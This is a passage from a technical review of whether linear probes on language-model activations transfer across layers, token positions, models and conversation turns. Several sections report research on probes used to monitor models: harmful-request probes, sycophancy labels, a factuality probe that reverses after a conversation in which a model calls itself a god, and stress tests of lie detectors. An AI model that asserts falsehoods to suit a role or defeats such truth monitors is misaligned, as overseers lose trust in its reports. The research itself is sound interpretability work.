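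The matrix was also asymmetric. Two dimensions of the Pythia stream take on extreme values from about the fifth layer onward, and the penalty was higher for translators trained on layers with these outliers and tested on layers without them than for the reverse. A translator can come to depend on a very large coordinate and make errors on layers that lack it. But some asymmetry would probably arise anyway, because the penalty compares a translator's score on the test layer with its score on the layer it was trained on. The first few layers contain less information about the next token, so a translator moved there would have a higher error even if the code were unchanged. Comparing it with the translator trained on the test layer would remove this effect.

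### What a translator does to the test

Applying a probe directly to another layer tests whether the content lies along the same direction at both layers. If a translator is added, the test shows whether an allowed map can align the two directions, which some kinds of map can always do.

Let *w* be the weights of a probe from layer 10 and *v* the best weights at layer 20. Consider the matrix

*M* = *wv*ᵀ / (*w*ᵀ*w*)

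Applying the old probe after this map gives *w*ᵀ*Mh* = *v*ᵀ*h*, which is the matched probe's score. A researcher who uses the labels to fit an unrestricted linear map can therefore find perfect transfer for any content that is linearly decodable at layer 20, even if the code is dynamic or reversed. Restricting the map to rotations doesn't prevent this when there is only one content, because any direction can be rotated onto any other. Nonlinear maps are even more permissive. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof-of-concept in which a sufficiently complex map matched even a randomly initialized network to a chosen account of how it computes.

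The test becomes informative again if the map must be found without the labels, or must work for contents not used to fit it. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so one rotation can map many contents correctly only if the angles between them are the same at both layers. Gangloff (2026) ran such a test in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. He represented each of 201 mathematical concepts, such as "ring" or "metric space", by the average activation for texts about it minus the average over all concepts. A linear map between layers, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicted the remaining quarter better than assuming that the vectors did not change, so part of the change with depth is common to many concepts.

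Fitting without labels does not settle how flexible the map should be. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, studied this question between models, where a probe always needs conversion. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through pairs of models from four families, fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's, and used it to transfer probes for properties such as whether a prompt is harmful. When the map was a rotation, the probes kept 94 to 99.5 percent of their above-chance AUC for several properties of the prompt. More flexible maps, even when fitted on up to 20,000 sentences, matched the two models' activations more closely but transferred the probes less well. These maps shrink some directions much more than others, which distorts the direction a probe needs.

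The type of probe mattered too. On a set of harmful prompts and innocent prompts that resemble them, transferred probes that used the plain class difference reached an AUC of 0.97, against 0.91 for logistic regression, which also accounts for how the activations vary. Correcting for shared noise can put large weights on directions in which activations vary little, where errors in the map do the most damage. The probe with the best matched score may therefore transfer badly.

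A translator fitted to the model's output may convert an intermediate step into the final answer it usually leads to. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. They describe a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, whose map is computed from the model itself as the average effect that a small change to the vector at one layer has on the final vectors at the same and later positions. Because this map is not fitted to the output, it is less able to add information the layer lacks, but its results are noisy in early layers and collapse toward the output in late ones.

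### Two blocks in Gemma-3-27B

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest recent matrix with no translator. The researchers repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between two tasks. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task. Linear probes then predicted the utilities of new tasks from the residual stream. The score is the correlation *r* between predicted and actual utilities. Like AUC, *r* stays the same if all predictions shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor, so it isn't affected by the overall changes in vector size that can make a fixed threshold fail.

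The matched probes give a smooth curve. They reached an *r* of about 0.6 as early as layer 2, peaked at 0.83 around layer 30 and declined slowly after that. Nothing in the curve hints at a change of code, but the matrix splits into two blocks:

| Comparison | Cosine between probe weights | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Within the later layers (about 26 to 59) | At least 0.5 from layer 29 on, and 0.8 or more for neighbors | Close to the matched score |
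| Between early (2 to 17) and later layers | Near zero | Poor in both directions |

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference vector is a single axis, stable across most of the network. "Most" is a generous description of the later block, which covers a little over half of the depth. The stability inside that block is convincing, though, because both the transfer scores and the cosines show it.

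The reason the blocks differ is less certain. The early layers could hold the same preference in another form, or the early probes could be detecting something correlated with it, such as the topic. Another experiment in the study makes the second explanation plausible. When the researchers removed the preference direction from layer 32 and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted utilities for familiar kinds of task nearly as well as before, but failed on topics it had not been trained on. Several directions therefore predict the utilities, but only one generalizes to new topics, and the early probes may depend on the others.

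A probe can have a high matched score in an early layer without detecting what it was trained to detect. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. But probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0 on negated versions of such statements at the same layers, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. They had presumably learned whether the words in a statement belong together, which "not" leaves unchanged. Probes from middle layers handled both kinds of statement. If an early probe like this failed on a middle layer, the failure would not show that the code for truth had changed direction, because the early probe never detected truth. Testing every probe on a second set of materials at its own layer before interpreting the matrix would expose this problem.

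Gilg and colleagues also compared probes at three tokens near the boundary between the user's turn and the assistant's: the marker that closes the user's turn, the token that names the assistant's role, and the final line break. In Gemma, the best probes at these positions differed by less than 0.01 in *r*. The researchers computed cosines across layers for two of these positions and found the same two blocks at both. Within the later block, probes from the two positions pointed in nearly the same direction. Averaging over the words of the task gave lower scores. The three tokens lie within a few positions of one another, so their agreement is little evidence of how probes would compare at positions far apart in a text. Adding the preference vector to the task's tokens changed Gemma's choices mainly at layers 17 to 26, earlier than the layer where decoding peaked.

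### Drift across many concepts

Other concepts also change direction with depth, as preference does. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked the class differences for 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, through 29 models. He divided the depth of each model into zones, each surrounding a peak in how well the two classes separate. The class differences at the first and last layers of a concept's main zone had an average cosine of 0.285, a turn of about 73 degrees. Estimates of the same direction from separate data had a cosine of 0.970, so estimation error explains little of the turn. Two unrelated directions in a space with 2,000 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.02, so part of the early direction usually survives. Henry took the absolute value of every cosine, which makes a complete reversal look like perfect stability.

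Probes from deeper layers did better, but the layer where the direction has just settled had no special advantage. Henry first compared probes from just after a zone with probes from its peak, and the later probes won in 341 of 493 cases. When he compared the same probes with ones from other layers at a similar depth, they won in only 263 cases, or 53 percent, which chance could easily produce.

Gangloff found that concept vectors at adjacent layers had cosines of 0.88 to 0.90, and that the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. If every layer turns the vector in a new direction with a cosine of 0.89, the cosine after ten layers is 0.89¹⁰, or 0.31, so small turns are enough to produce this fading. As in Gemma, the layers formed blocks, in this case three, with boundaries at about 25 and 70 percent of the depth. Vectors for arbitrary "pseudo-concepts" drifted at the same rate, which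 suggests that the drift is a general property of the residual stream and reveals little about how the model handles any particular concept. Studies of a single concept need such a control before they describe its code as dynamic.

Meanwhile, the relations between the concepts stayed nearly constant, with similarities of 0.98 to 0.99. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports the same pattern for directions that make a model more or less willing to take risks. The directions rotated with depth, but the relations between them at any one layer persisted. Averaging each direction over the layers before comparing them destroyed those relations, because it mixed almost perpendicular vectors. The direction that came from giving the model a risk-taking persona was more stable than the rest, keeping a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16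 layers. Spaak and colleagues found a similar pattern in the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, where the distances between remembered locations were largely preserved while the directions separating them changed.

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) use King and Dehaene's matrix and report that the code for word order reverses between early and late layers. In Greek, "Anna saw the dog" can also be written "saw Anna the dog" with the same meaning. They trained probes to tell the usual order from the verb-first order in a Greek-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and two variants. Probes trained on layers 5 to 19 generally worked on one another's layers. Probes trained on layers 20 to 31 had an AUC below chance on early layers, and the signs of the probes' weights flipped at around layer 22.

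The researchers emphasize that the late probe classified 99.3 percent of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order. But it also classified 98.0 percent of the usual-order sentences that way, so its accuracy was 49.3 percent. A misplaced threshold makes a probe give nearly every sentence the same label like this. If the code had reversed and the threshold still fitted, the probe would have labeled most of the usual-order sentences verb-first. The below-chance AUC is better evidence of a reversal because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but matched decoding had fallen toward chance in the final layers, so the late probe learned from a weak signal.

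These probes used four summary numbers per sentence and layer (the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations) rather than the residual-stream vectors themselves. A sign flip could mean, for example, that verb-first sentences produce more variable activations in early layers and less variable ones in late layers. That change would be real, but it would not show that any direction in the residual stream had reversed. Repeating the analysis on the full vectors would settle whether one had.

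### Features that appear at one layer

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose in advance what content to look for. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers usually train one per layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a latent at layer 5 is the same as one at layer 6. Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on the vectors from all layers, so each latent had the same direction at every layer. If the residual stream simply preserves what earlier layers have written, a latent that becomes active at one layer should stay active in later ones.

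For an individual token, a latent was typically active at only one layer, but that layer varied from token to token. The researchers measured this using the variance of the layer number at which a latent is active. Pooled over 10 million tokens, the variance for a single latent was 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all latents together. For one latent and one token, it was only about 1 to 10 percent of that latent's pooled variance.

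Lawson and colleagues expected latents to stay active across more layers if they used tuned lens translators to convert each layer's vectors before passing them to the autoencoder. The translators made less difference than expected. Activity spread over somewhat more layers on single prompts, but it became more concentrated when pooled over tokens. Since the overall pattern stayed the same, a shared change of coordinates is not the main reason latents switch off.

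The autoencoder's design could be one reason latents switch off in later layers, since it usually allowed only 32 to be active for each vector. As later layers add more to the residual stream, a contribution of constant size becomes a smaller share of the vector. Its latent can then drop out of the top 32, even though an ordinary probe would still find the contribution. A latent switching off is therefore weak evidence that its direction has disappeared.

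The variation between tokens can affect generalization matrices much as jitter does in brain recordings. Every text passes through the same number of layers, but different texts may reach a given stage of processing at different layers. Suppose a feature is active at exactly one layer for each text, anywhere from layer 10 to layer 20. The average class difference then keeps the same direction over all eleven layers, and the matrix shows a square, even though the feature lasts for only one layer in each text.

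### A rotated direction with almost no loss of accuracy

A probe sometimes loses little performance when the difference between classes changes direction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both the change in direction and the probe's performance while holding the layer fixed and changing the model. He trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that contain the same alarming words (killing a person, killing a computer process). He then applied the probes unchanged to successors of each model. One successor had been distilled, meaning that its developers had trained it further on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

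The table gives the results for the distilled models. "Share kept" is the transferred probe's d′ divided by the d′ of a probe trained on the successor.

| Base model | Turn of the class difference | Cosine | Share kept | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 |
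| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 |

The second type of successor, which the developer tuned to follow instructions, gave similar results, with turns of 17 to 34 degrees and AUC changes of −0.006 to +0.027.

The way these scores are calculated explains much of the apparent conflict. By the cosine formula, a turn of 35 degrees leaves 82 percent of d′, and AUC changes slowly when it is already high. The distilled Llama model's own probe had an AUC of 0.93. Multiplying its d′ by 0.82 predicts an AUC of 0.89 for the transferred probe, which reached 0.90. The table shows even smaller changes because it compares the transferred probe's score on each successor with its score on the base model, and the successors were slightly easier to decode.

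The probes also kept more than the cosine predicts in all four families, but this excess is tentative because there are only four families and the uncertainty in each is wide. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn does not affect the probe's score. A linear probe's score changes only with movement along its weights. Suppose the base model's class difference is 2 on axis 1 and 0 on axis 2, and the successor's is 2 and 1.4, a turn of 35 degrees. If the noise on axis 1 is 1, a probe that uses only that axis has a d′ of 2 in both models. If the noise on axis 2 is also 1, a probe trained on the successor can reach 2.44, and the old probe keeps 82 percent of that. If the noise on axis 2 is 4, the successor's probe reaches only 2.03, and the old probe keeps 98 percent. In whitened coordinates, the turn in this second case is only 10 degrees.

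This may also be why probes in Gemma's later block transferred so well even though some of their weight vectors had cosines of only about 0.5. Angles between raw vectors are a poor guide to transfer, and a few very large coordinates can distort them further. In one of Tsatsos's models, the unscaled cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. He therefore divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring the angles in the table. Under distillation, 38 control directions for labels unrelated to safety turned by roughly similar amounts, so the turn is a general effect of distillation, much like the general drift with depth that Gangloff found.

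A model's coordinates can change even when its outputs don't. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models always give the same outputs, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map plus a shift converts one model's final-layer vectors into the other's. This map can turn the direction that represents a given content by a large angle. Lee and Kondor propose comparing models only after removing the directions that none of the probes under consideration can detect. Distilled models don't give the same outputs as their base models, so the exact theorem doesn't cover them, but the paper also proves an approximate version.

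However, probes do not always transfer well between a model and its successor. Gilg and colleagues trained the larger model Qwen-3.5-122B to adopt a sadistic persona. A preference probe from the original model had an *r* of −0.10 on the new one, and a probe from the new model had an *r* of 0.05 on the original, while probes tested on the model they were trained on reached 0.71 and 0.94. The labels may explain the difference from Tsatsos's result. Whether a request is unsafe stays the same when the model changes, but the sadistic model had different preferences, so the probe had to predict something new. Similarly, Alpman and Altun's probes transferred well for properties of the prompt but worse for sycophancy, where the label is whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of their logistic-regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because some prompts belonged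 to different classes for different models. When the label depends on the model's own behavior, poor transfer can reflect a change in that behavior as well as a change in the code.

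## Testing a transformer probe at other token positions and later in a conversation

Token position is a closer match to time than depth is, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position while the context grows by one token at a time. The layer now stays fixed, and the matrix has a row for each position where the researcher trains a probe and a column for each position where they test it.

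A code would stay stable across token positions for a different reason. The residual stream carries content from layer to layer but not from one position to the next, so the vector at each new position starts from the new token alone and receives earlier content only through attention. If the same direction carries a text's topic at token 50 and at token 500, the model must have retrieved the topic again and written it in the same form. The model uses the same weights at every position, which makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it.

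A transformer can also retrieve earlier content only when it is needed. Suppose a text says that a meeting is on Tuesday, continues for 200 words about something else and then contains a question about the day. A probe for the day might succeed at "Tuesday", fail for the next 200 words and succeed again at the question, even though the vector at "Tuesday" would remain available throughout.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, which also weakens the analogy between its position signals and the brain's moving speech code. Gadonneix and colleagues describe those signals as placing successive tokens in nearly orthogonal dimensions. But a transformer can use the same direction for the same content at every position because, unlike a patch of cortex, a token's vector doesn't have to hold several speech sounds at once. In designs that add a position vector to each token, both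 classes shift by the same amount at the input, which changes the probe's threshold but not the difference between the classes.

The vector at each position also reflects which word is there, and this can lower a probe's AUC even when the class difference stays the same. Suppose two classes of content are separated by 2 along the probe's axis, with a noise standard deviation of 1, so the AUC is 0.92. If the probe is then tested at positions with many different words, and word identity adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 2 along the same axis, the total noise standard deviation rises to √5 and the AUC falls to 0.74. Researchers can reduce this problem by always testing at the same word or by subtracting each word's average vector.

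### What a failed transfer can mean

A matched probe, trained at the new position, shows whether the content is there to be found:

| Matched probe at the new position | Transferred probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | The content is absent or not linearly decodable |
| Good | Good AUC, poor accuracy | The direction is the same, but the threshold no longer fits |
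| Good | AUC near chance | The direction has changed |
| Good | AUC below chance | The code has reversed, or the labels no longer match the content |

A probe can fail at a token position because the information isn't there yet, as in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026). Li and Kim gave 25 language models pairs of sentences such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". At "dogs", neither sentence contains an error yet, and matched probes found no reliable difference. At the verb and at the final punctuation mark, probes could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in every model, though much more often in large models than in small ones. Li and Kim subtracted each token's average vector so that the probes couldn't succeed just by recognizing the word "likes".

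More probes succeeded at the final mark, but those that succeeded at the verb were more accurate on average. Li and Kim suggest that the models maintain a representation of grammaticality and update it as the sentence unfolds. They tested each probe only in the region where it was trained, which fills only the diagonal of the matrix, so the models could encode grammaticality along different directions at the verb and the final mark. Training a probe at one and testing it at the other would show whether the directions differ, but even successful transfer would not show whether the model copied the information from the verb or recomputed it at the end.

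Content can also be missing because the model hasn't computed it yet. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict which token a model would generate several positions later. In ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was indistinguishable from that of a guess based on word frequency at every layer of the three models. If a probe for a word fails eight tokens before the word appears, there is little reason to think the model already represents the word in another code.

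Content may also be only partly available at the new position. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), matched probes were always right at the end of a prompt's worked examples, but their accuracy at the first token of the new query was 62.5 to 83.3 percent, depending on the layer. Those lower scores are the baseline for a probe trained at the end of the examples and tested at the first query token.

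The clearest case of a misplaced threshold is in a small transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained it on sequences in which each token is one move, such as placing a 5 in row 1, column 1. They trained 243 probes at the token that ends the list of starting clues. Each probe predicted whether a particular digit was already in a particular row, column or box. The probes were perfect in the middle layers.

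When the same probes were applied to later moves without retraining, the AUC for those from layers 4 to 7 stayed at about 1.0, but accuracy fell toward zero as the grid filled up. Kniazev and Fijalkow explain that nearly every digit is eventually present in nearly every row, column and box, so a threshold chosen for a sparse board stops working. The accuracy measure also exaggerated the loss because it required a whole group of probes to be right at once. If 27 probes are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, all of them are right only 6 percent of the time.

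Sudoku also shows why the labels should match the current board. When the model places a 5 in row 1, the answer to "is there a 5 in row 1?" changes from no to yes. Kniazev and Fijalkow scored each probe against the current board. If they had kept the labels from the starting board, the AUC would have fallen as well, making a stable code for changing content look unstable.

Some transfers between positions do seem to fail at least partly because the code changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes from base language models to versions that had been trained further to act as assistants (post-training). The probes worked at the tokens of the text being judged but less well at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. For judgments of authorship, d′ at that position fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Matched probes could still decode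 the information there, so its form had changed. In four of the six model families, however, matched probes also did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training, so some of the information had weakened too.

Transfer also varies between models. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at a token that prompts for a true-or-false verdict, then applied them at the end of texts without that token. A nonlinear probe transferred well in Gemma-2-2b, but transfer was near chance in Llama-3.2-3b and not significant in Qwen-2.5-3b. Successful transfer in one model is therefore weak evidence that a probe will transfer in another. The low score in Llama alone doesn't show that the code changed, since the model may not form a verdict until prompted for one.

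A code can be more general at one token position than at another. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to identify which role a person played in a sentence, using pairs such as doctor and nurse. At the word for the person, these probes also worked on pairs they had not been trained on. At the end of the sentence, their accuracy on new pairs was about 28 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance, although probes could still decode the role within a pair. Testing only one of these positions would have been misleading about the sentence as a whole.

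### Content that lasts along a text

Another way to study persistence is to dispense with labels and compare the activations directly. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, average the dot product between a layer's vectors at two positions separated by a lag τ:

*c*(τ) = E[*φ*(*T* − τ) · *φ*(*T*)]

Here *φ* is the activation vector after subtracting its mean and scaling it to a standard size, and *T* is a reference position. Content that stays in the same direction at both positions adds to this average, so a slow decline with τ suggests lasting content in a stable code.

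The first test used artificial sequences of 32 tokens, generated from a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol produces two symbols on the level below, so symbols one, two and three levels above the tokens govern two, four and eight tokens respectively. Deeper layers of the trained transformer represented higher levels of the tree, and *c*(τ) declined more slowly in those layers. In one deep layer, symbols that stayed encoded over the stretch they govern accounted for 55 to 95 percent of the measured values. With ordinary text, *c*(τ) also declined more slowly in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B. This resembles the speech results, where larger units of language tended to have longer-lasting patterns.

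A fall in *c*(τ), like a failed probe, can mean either that the content ended or that it moved to another direction. Cagnetta and Acevedo use sparse autoencoders to identify lasting content in natural text. Each latent has a fixed direction by design, so content that changed direction midway would appear as one latent switching off and another switching on.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, criticize sparse autoencoders for a related reason. The usual training procedure handles each position separately, which amounts to assuming that the latents at one position are independent of those at all others, and that about the same number of latents is enough everywhere. Language model activations violate both assumptions. The number of dimensions needed to describe them grows along the text, and the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80 percent of the variance of a vector.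 The fixed limit on active latents could therefore make latents drop out late in a text, much as it could in deep layers.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part that can be predicted from earlier positions and a part that is new. They then separated the activations into slow and fast fluctuations and measured how similar each code was to them, on a scale where 1 means identical structure:

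| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three standard sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed when the next one began. Standard autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by word, so a researcher using one to test whether a topic or scene persists could easily get the wrong answer.

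But Lubana and colleagues change only one of the two assumptions that a temporal generalization test would question. Their method allows a feature's activity to depend on the past, but it still assumes that a direction has the same meaning at the start and the end of a text. Because the method uses one dictionary of directions for both parts and at all positions, it can't represent a change in a direction's meaning.

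Diffusion language models offer something closer to repeated measurements of the same neurons. They start with a text in which many tokens are masked and fill them in over a series of denoising steps. Each step applies the same weights to the same positions, so word position no longer varies with time. As with positions in an ordinary transformer, activations don't carry over from one step to the next. The model recomputes them from the partly completed text.

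Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, recorded the final layer of the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA over 32 such steps. One set of probes served all steps, and another had separate weights for each step. At the last step, their accuracies were:

| Content of the masked position | Shared probe | Probe for that step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 60.2% | 58.6% |
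| Exact token | 15.5% | 14.6% |

The shared probes thus did at least as well as probes matched to each step. Their small advantage is well within the variation between runs for part of speech, and they may have benefited from more training data. This result is consistent with a stable code, but without a test on steps left out of training, the shared probe could also be summing patterns that differ between steps. What the probes could read also had little room to change, since the shared probe's accuracy for part of speech was already 57.9 percent at the first step.

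### A factuality probe over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a reversal in Gemma 3 27B, the same model that showed two blocks of layers for preferences. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They inserted each answer in turn as the model's reply and recorded the residual stream at the "Yes" or "No" token. A logistic regression probe learned to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

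Testing at these tokens avoids the problem of varying words. The probe is always applied to a "Yes" or a "No" that answers a question, whether the question comes at the start or after a long conversation, and only the preceding text differs.

To measure how well the probe separates the answers, Lampinen and colleagues use a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's output before conversion to a probability, *a*ᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 3. Like AUC, the margin is therefore unaffected by such shifts, which would make a fixed threshold misclassify answers. This mattered because one of the conversations moved all answers somewhat toward the non-factual side. A negative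 margin means the non-factual answers tend to score higher.

In the first test, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples of inverted answers follow. After the announcement alone, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers much less well. After the examples, the margin between the two kinds of answer was negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way, and both effects also appeared, with more noise, in the smaller model Qwen3 14B.

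The probe may never have learned factuality. In an empty context, the factual answer is also the one the model would give, so a probe could succeed by detecting which answer the model would give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both the empty context and opposite day, always labeled by the facts, so that it had to rely on whatever does not reverse between the two.

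The fact that such a probe can work shows that the class difference does not reverse exactly, because no fixed readout could separate the classes both before and after an exact reversal. Suppose factual and non-factual answers differ by 2 along an axis for truth and by 3 along an axis for the expected answer, with a noise standard deviation of 1 on each. On opposite day, the second difference becomes −3 and the first stays at 2. A probe trained in the empty context falls from an AUC of 0.99 to 0.16, but one that uses only the truth axis has an AUC of 0.92 in both contexts.

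The researchers then tested the new probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier published work, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had, and asked their questions at different points in each.

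The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as basic science facts, but reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, so by the end the probe ranked the non-factual answers as more factual. The effect was fairly consistent across the layers that could reliably distinguish factual answers, which started at about layers 24 to 26. The researchers got a similar result when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

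Several variations suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the subject:

- In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side that the model was speaking for.
- After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still much less than the conversations.
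- When the user ended the chakra conversation by asking the model to review its replies, and the model criticized them, the margin moved a good part of the way back.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals. The 4-billion version showed little reliable change, but it may be worse at following a long conversation. Adding a direction to the activations (steering) could also have opposite effects before and after the chakra conversation.

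Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and had to write new questions for each one. They also note that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing.

### Reversed code or new content

The margin may be negative because the code for factuality reversed, as the code for a remembered location did in some monkey neurons. Or the code may have stayed the same while the content it represents changed. The probe would then be reading something like "someone in the present role would assert this", and the role in the chakra conversation calls for different assertions.

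In the monkeys, behavior helps decide between these explanations. They still had to look at the original location after the delay, so it is unlikely that the memory had switched to the opposite place. The change must have been in how the neurons represented it. Gemma's behavior points the other way. Lampinen and colleagues report how often the model's own answers were correct, which can be set beside the sign of the probe's margin:

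| Questions | Context | Model's answers correct | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Empty | 99.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Opposite day | 11.8% | Negative (original probe) |
| General facts | After consciousness conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| General facts | After chakra conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Empty | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | After consciousness conversation | 36.4% | Negative |
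| Chakras | Empty | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | After chakra conversation | 0% | Negative |

The margin is positive wherever the model answers most questions correctly and negative wherever it answers most of them incorrectly. This is what we would expect from a stable code for what the role asserts. A general reversal of the factuality code does not fit this pattern, because it should also have affected the science questions asked after the conversations, which were tested with the same probe, at the same kind of token, in the same context. A reversal could explain it only if the code reversed for chakras but not for physics, and any later layer that used the code would then need information about the topic to tell true from false.

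The refitted probe can't just be reading the model's next reply, which complicates the simplest version of this account. It was trained to favor the factual answer on opposite day, even though the model gives that answer only 11.8 percent of the time. The probe may read what someone in the model's role would take to be true. Someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and says the reverse, while a character who claims to be a god presents the claim as sincere. The account fits both results, but it is a guess made after seeing them.

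Probe scores alone can't show whether the code or the content has reversed, because both reversals produce the same activations. Let *y* be the researcher's label, +1 for a factual answer and −1 for a non-factual one. Let *c* be the content, meaning what the model represents about the answer, and let *s* be the sign of the code, so the activation along the probe's axis is *s* × *c*. At the start, *s* is +1 and *c* equals *y*. If the code reverses, *s* becomes −1 and the activation is −*y*. If the content reverses instead, *c* becomes −*y* and the activation is again −*y*.

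A matched probe was the remedy for missing content, but it doesn't help here. If it were trained on the chakra questions at the end of the conversation, with the factual labels, it would learn the opposite weights and do well in either case. The problem is that the researcher fixed the labels in advance, which is like scoring the Sudoku probes against the starting board for the whole game.

### Crossing truth with the role's beliefs

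A comparison that could decide between the explanations needs answers on which truth and the role's beliefs vary independently, all about the topic of the conversation. The original probe, trained in the empty context, then makes different predictions for each explanation:

| Answer | Factuality code unchanged | Factuality code reversed | Stable code for the role's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the role agrees | High | Low | High |
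| True, but the role disagrees | High | Low | Low |
| False, but the role agrees | Low | High | High |
| False, and the role disagrees | Low | High | Low |

After the chakra conversation, the model got every topical question wrong, so those answers all fall into the two middle rows, where a reversed code and a code for the role's beliefs predict the same scores. Answers to the general questions fall mostly into the top and bottom rows. Their scores fit a code for the role's beliefs better, but those questions aren't about chakras. The test lacks questions about chakras that the role would answer correctly, such as whether the idea comes from India.

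The existing data may allow a smaller version of this test. After the consciousness conversation, Gemma still answered 36.4 percent of the questions on that topic correctly. If the probe follows the role, the margin should have stayed positive on those questions and reversed on the rest, whereas it should have turned negative on all of them if the code for the whole topic reversed. The questions about the model's identity would provide another check. Accuracy on them fell from 90.0 to 63.3 percent after the chakra conversation, and their margin should have shrunk more than that of the science questions.

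A probe that seems to track agreement with the role may instead track how probable an answer is, since a model playing a role is more likely to produce answers that suit it. One way to separate the two is to describe a character who privately believes something false but may or may not say so. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind, with examples such as a person who believes that 7 × 6 is 13. In another of its tests, earlier examples in the prompt made false answers more likely than true ones. In a third, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction.

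Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came close to the full comparison. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and wrote statements that varied both in whether they are true by present-day knowledge and in whether the character would have believed them. For example, the claim that light travels through an invisible aether is false, but it would have seemed true to Darwin. When a prompt assigned the model a character, it spoke in character, but the scores of a truth probe changed little overall. For all 15 characters, though, false statements that the character would have believed scored somewhat higher than other false statements, relative to their scores without the character.

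In this experiment, the probe's output depended mostly on present-day truth and less on the role, and it showed no sign of a reversal. Several differences from the Gemma experiment could explain this. The Gemma conversations contained long arguments for the claims that the questions tested, whereas the Llama prompts described a person. The models and the probes' training data also differed. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, so the role wasn't asserting them, but scoring them in the model's turn made no significant difference.

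Von Klinski and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the choice of probe. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B. The models answered both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. The researchers placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the prompt. Many of eight earlier probes for truth or deception failed under these conditions, and all of them failed at least one of the three tests for probability, private belief and instruction-following.

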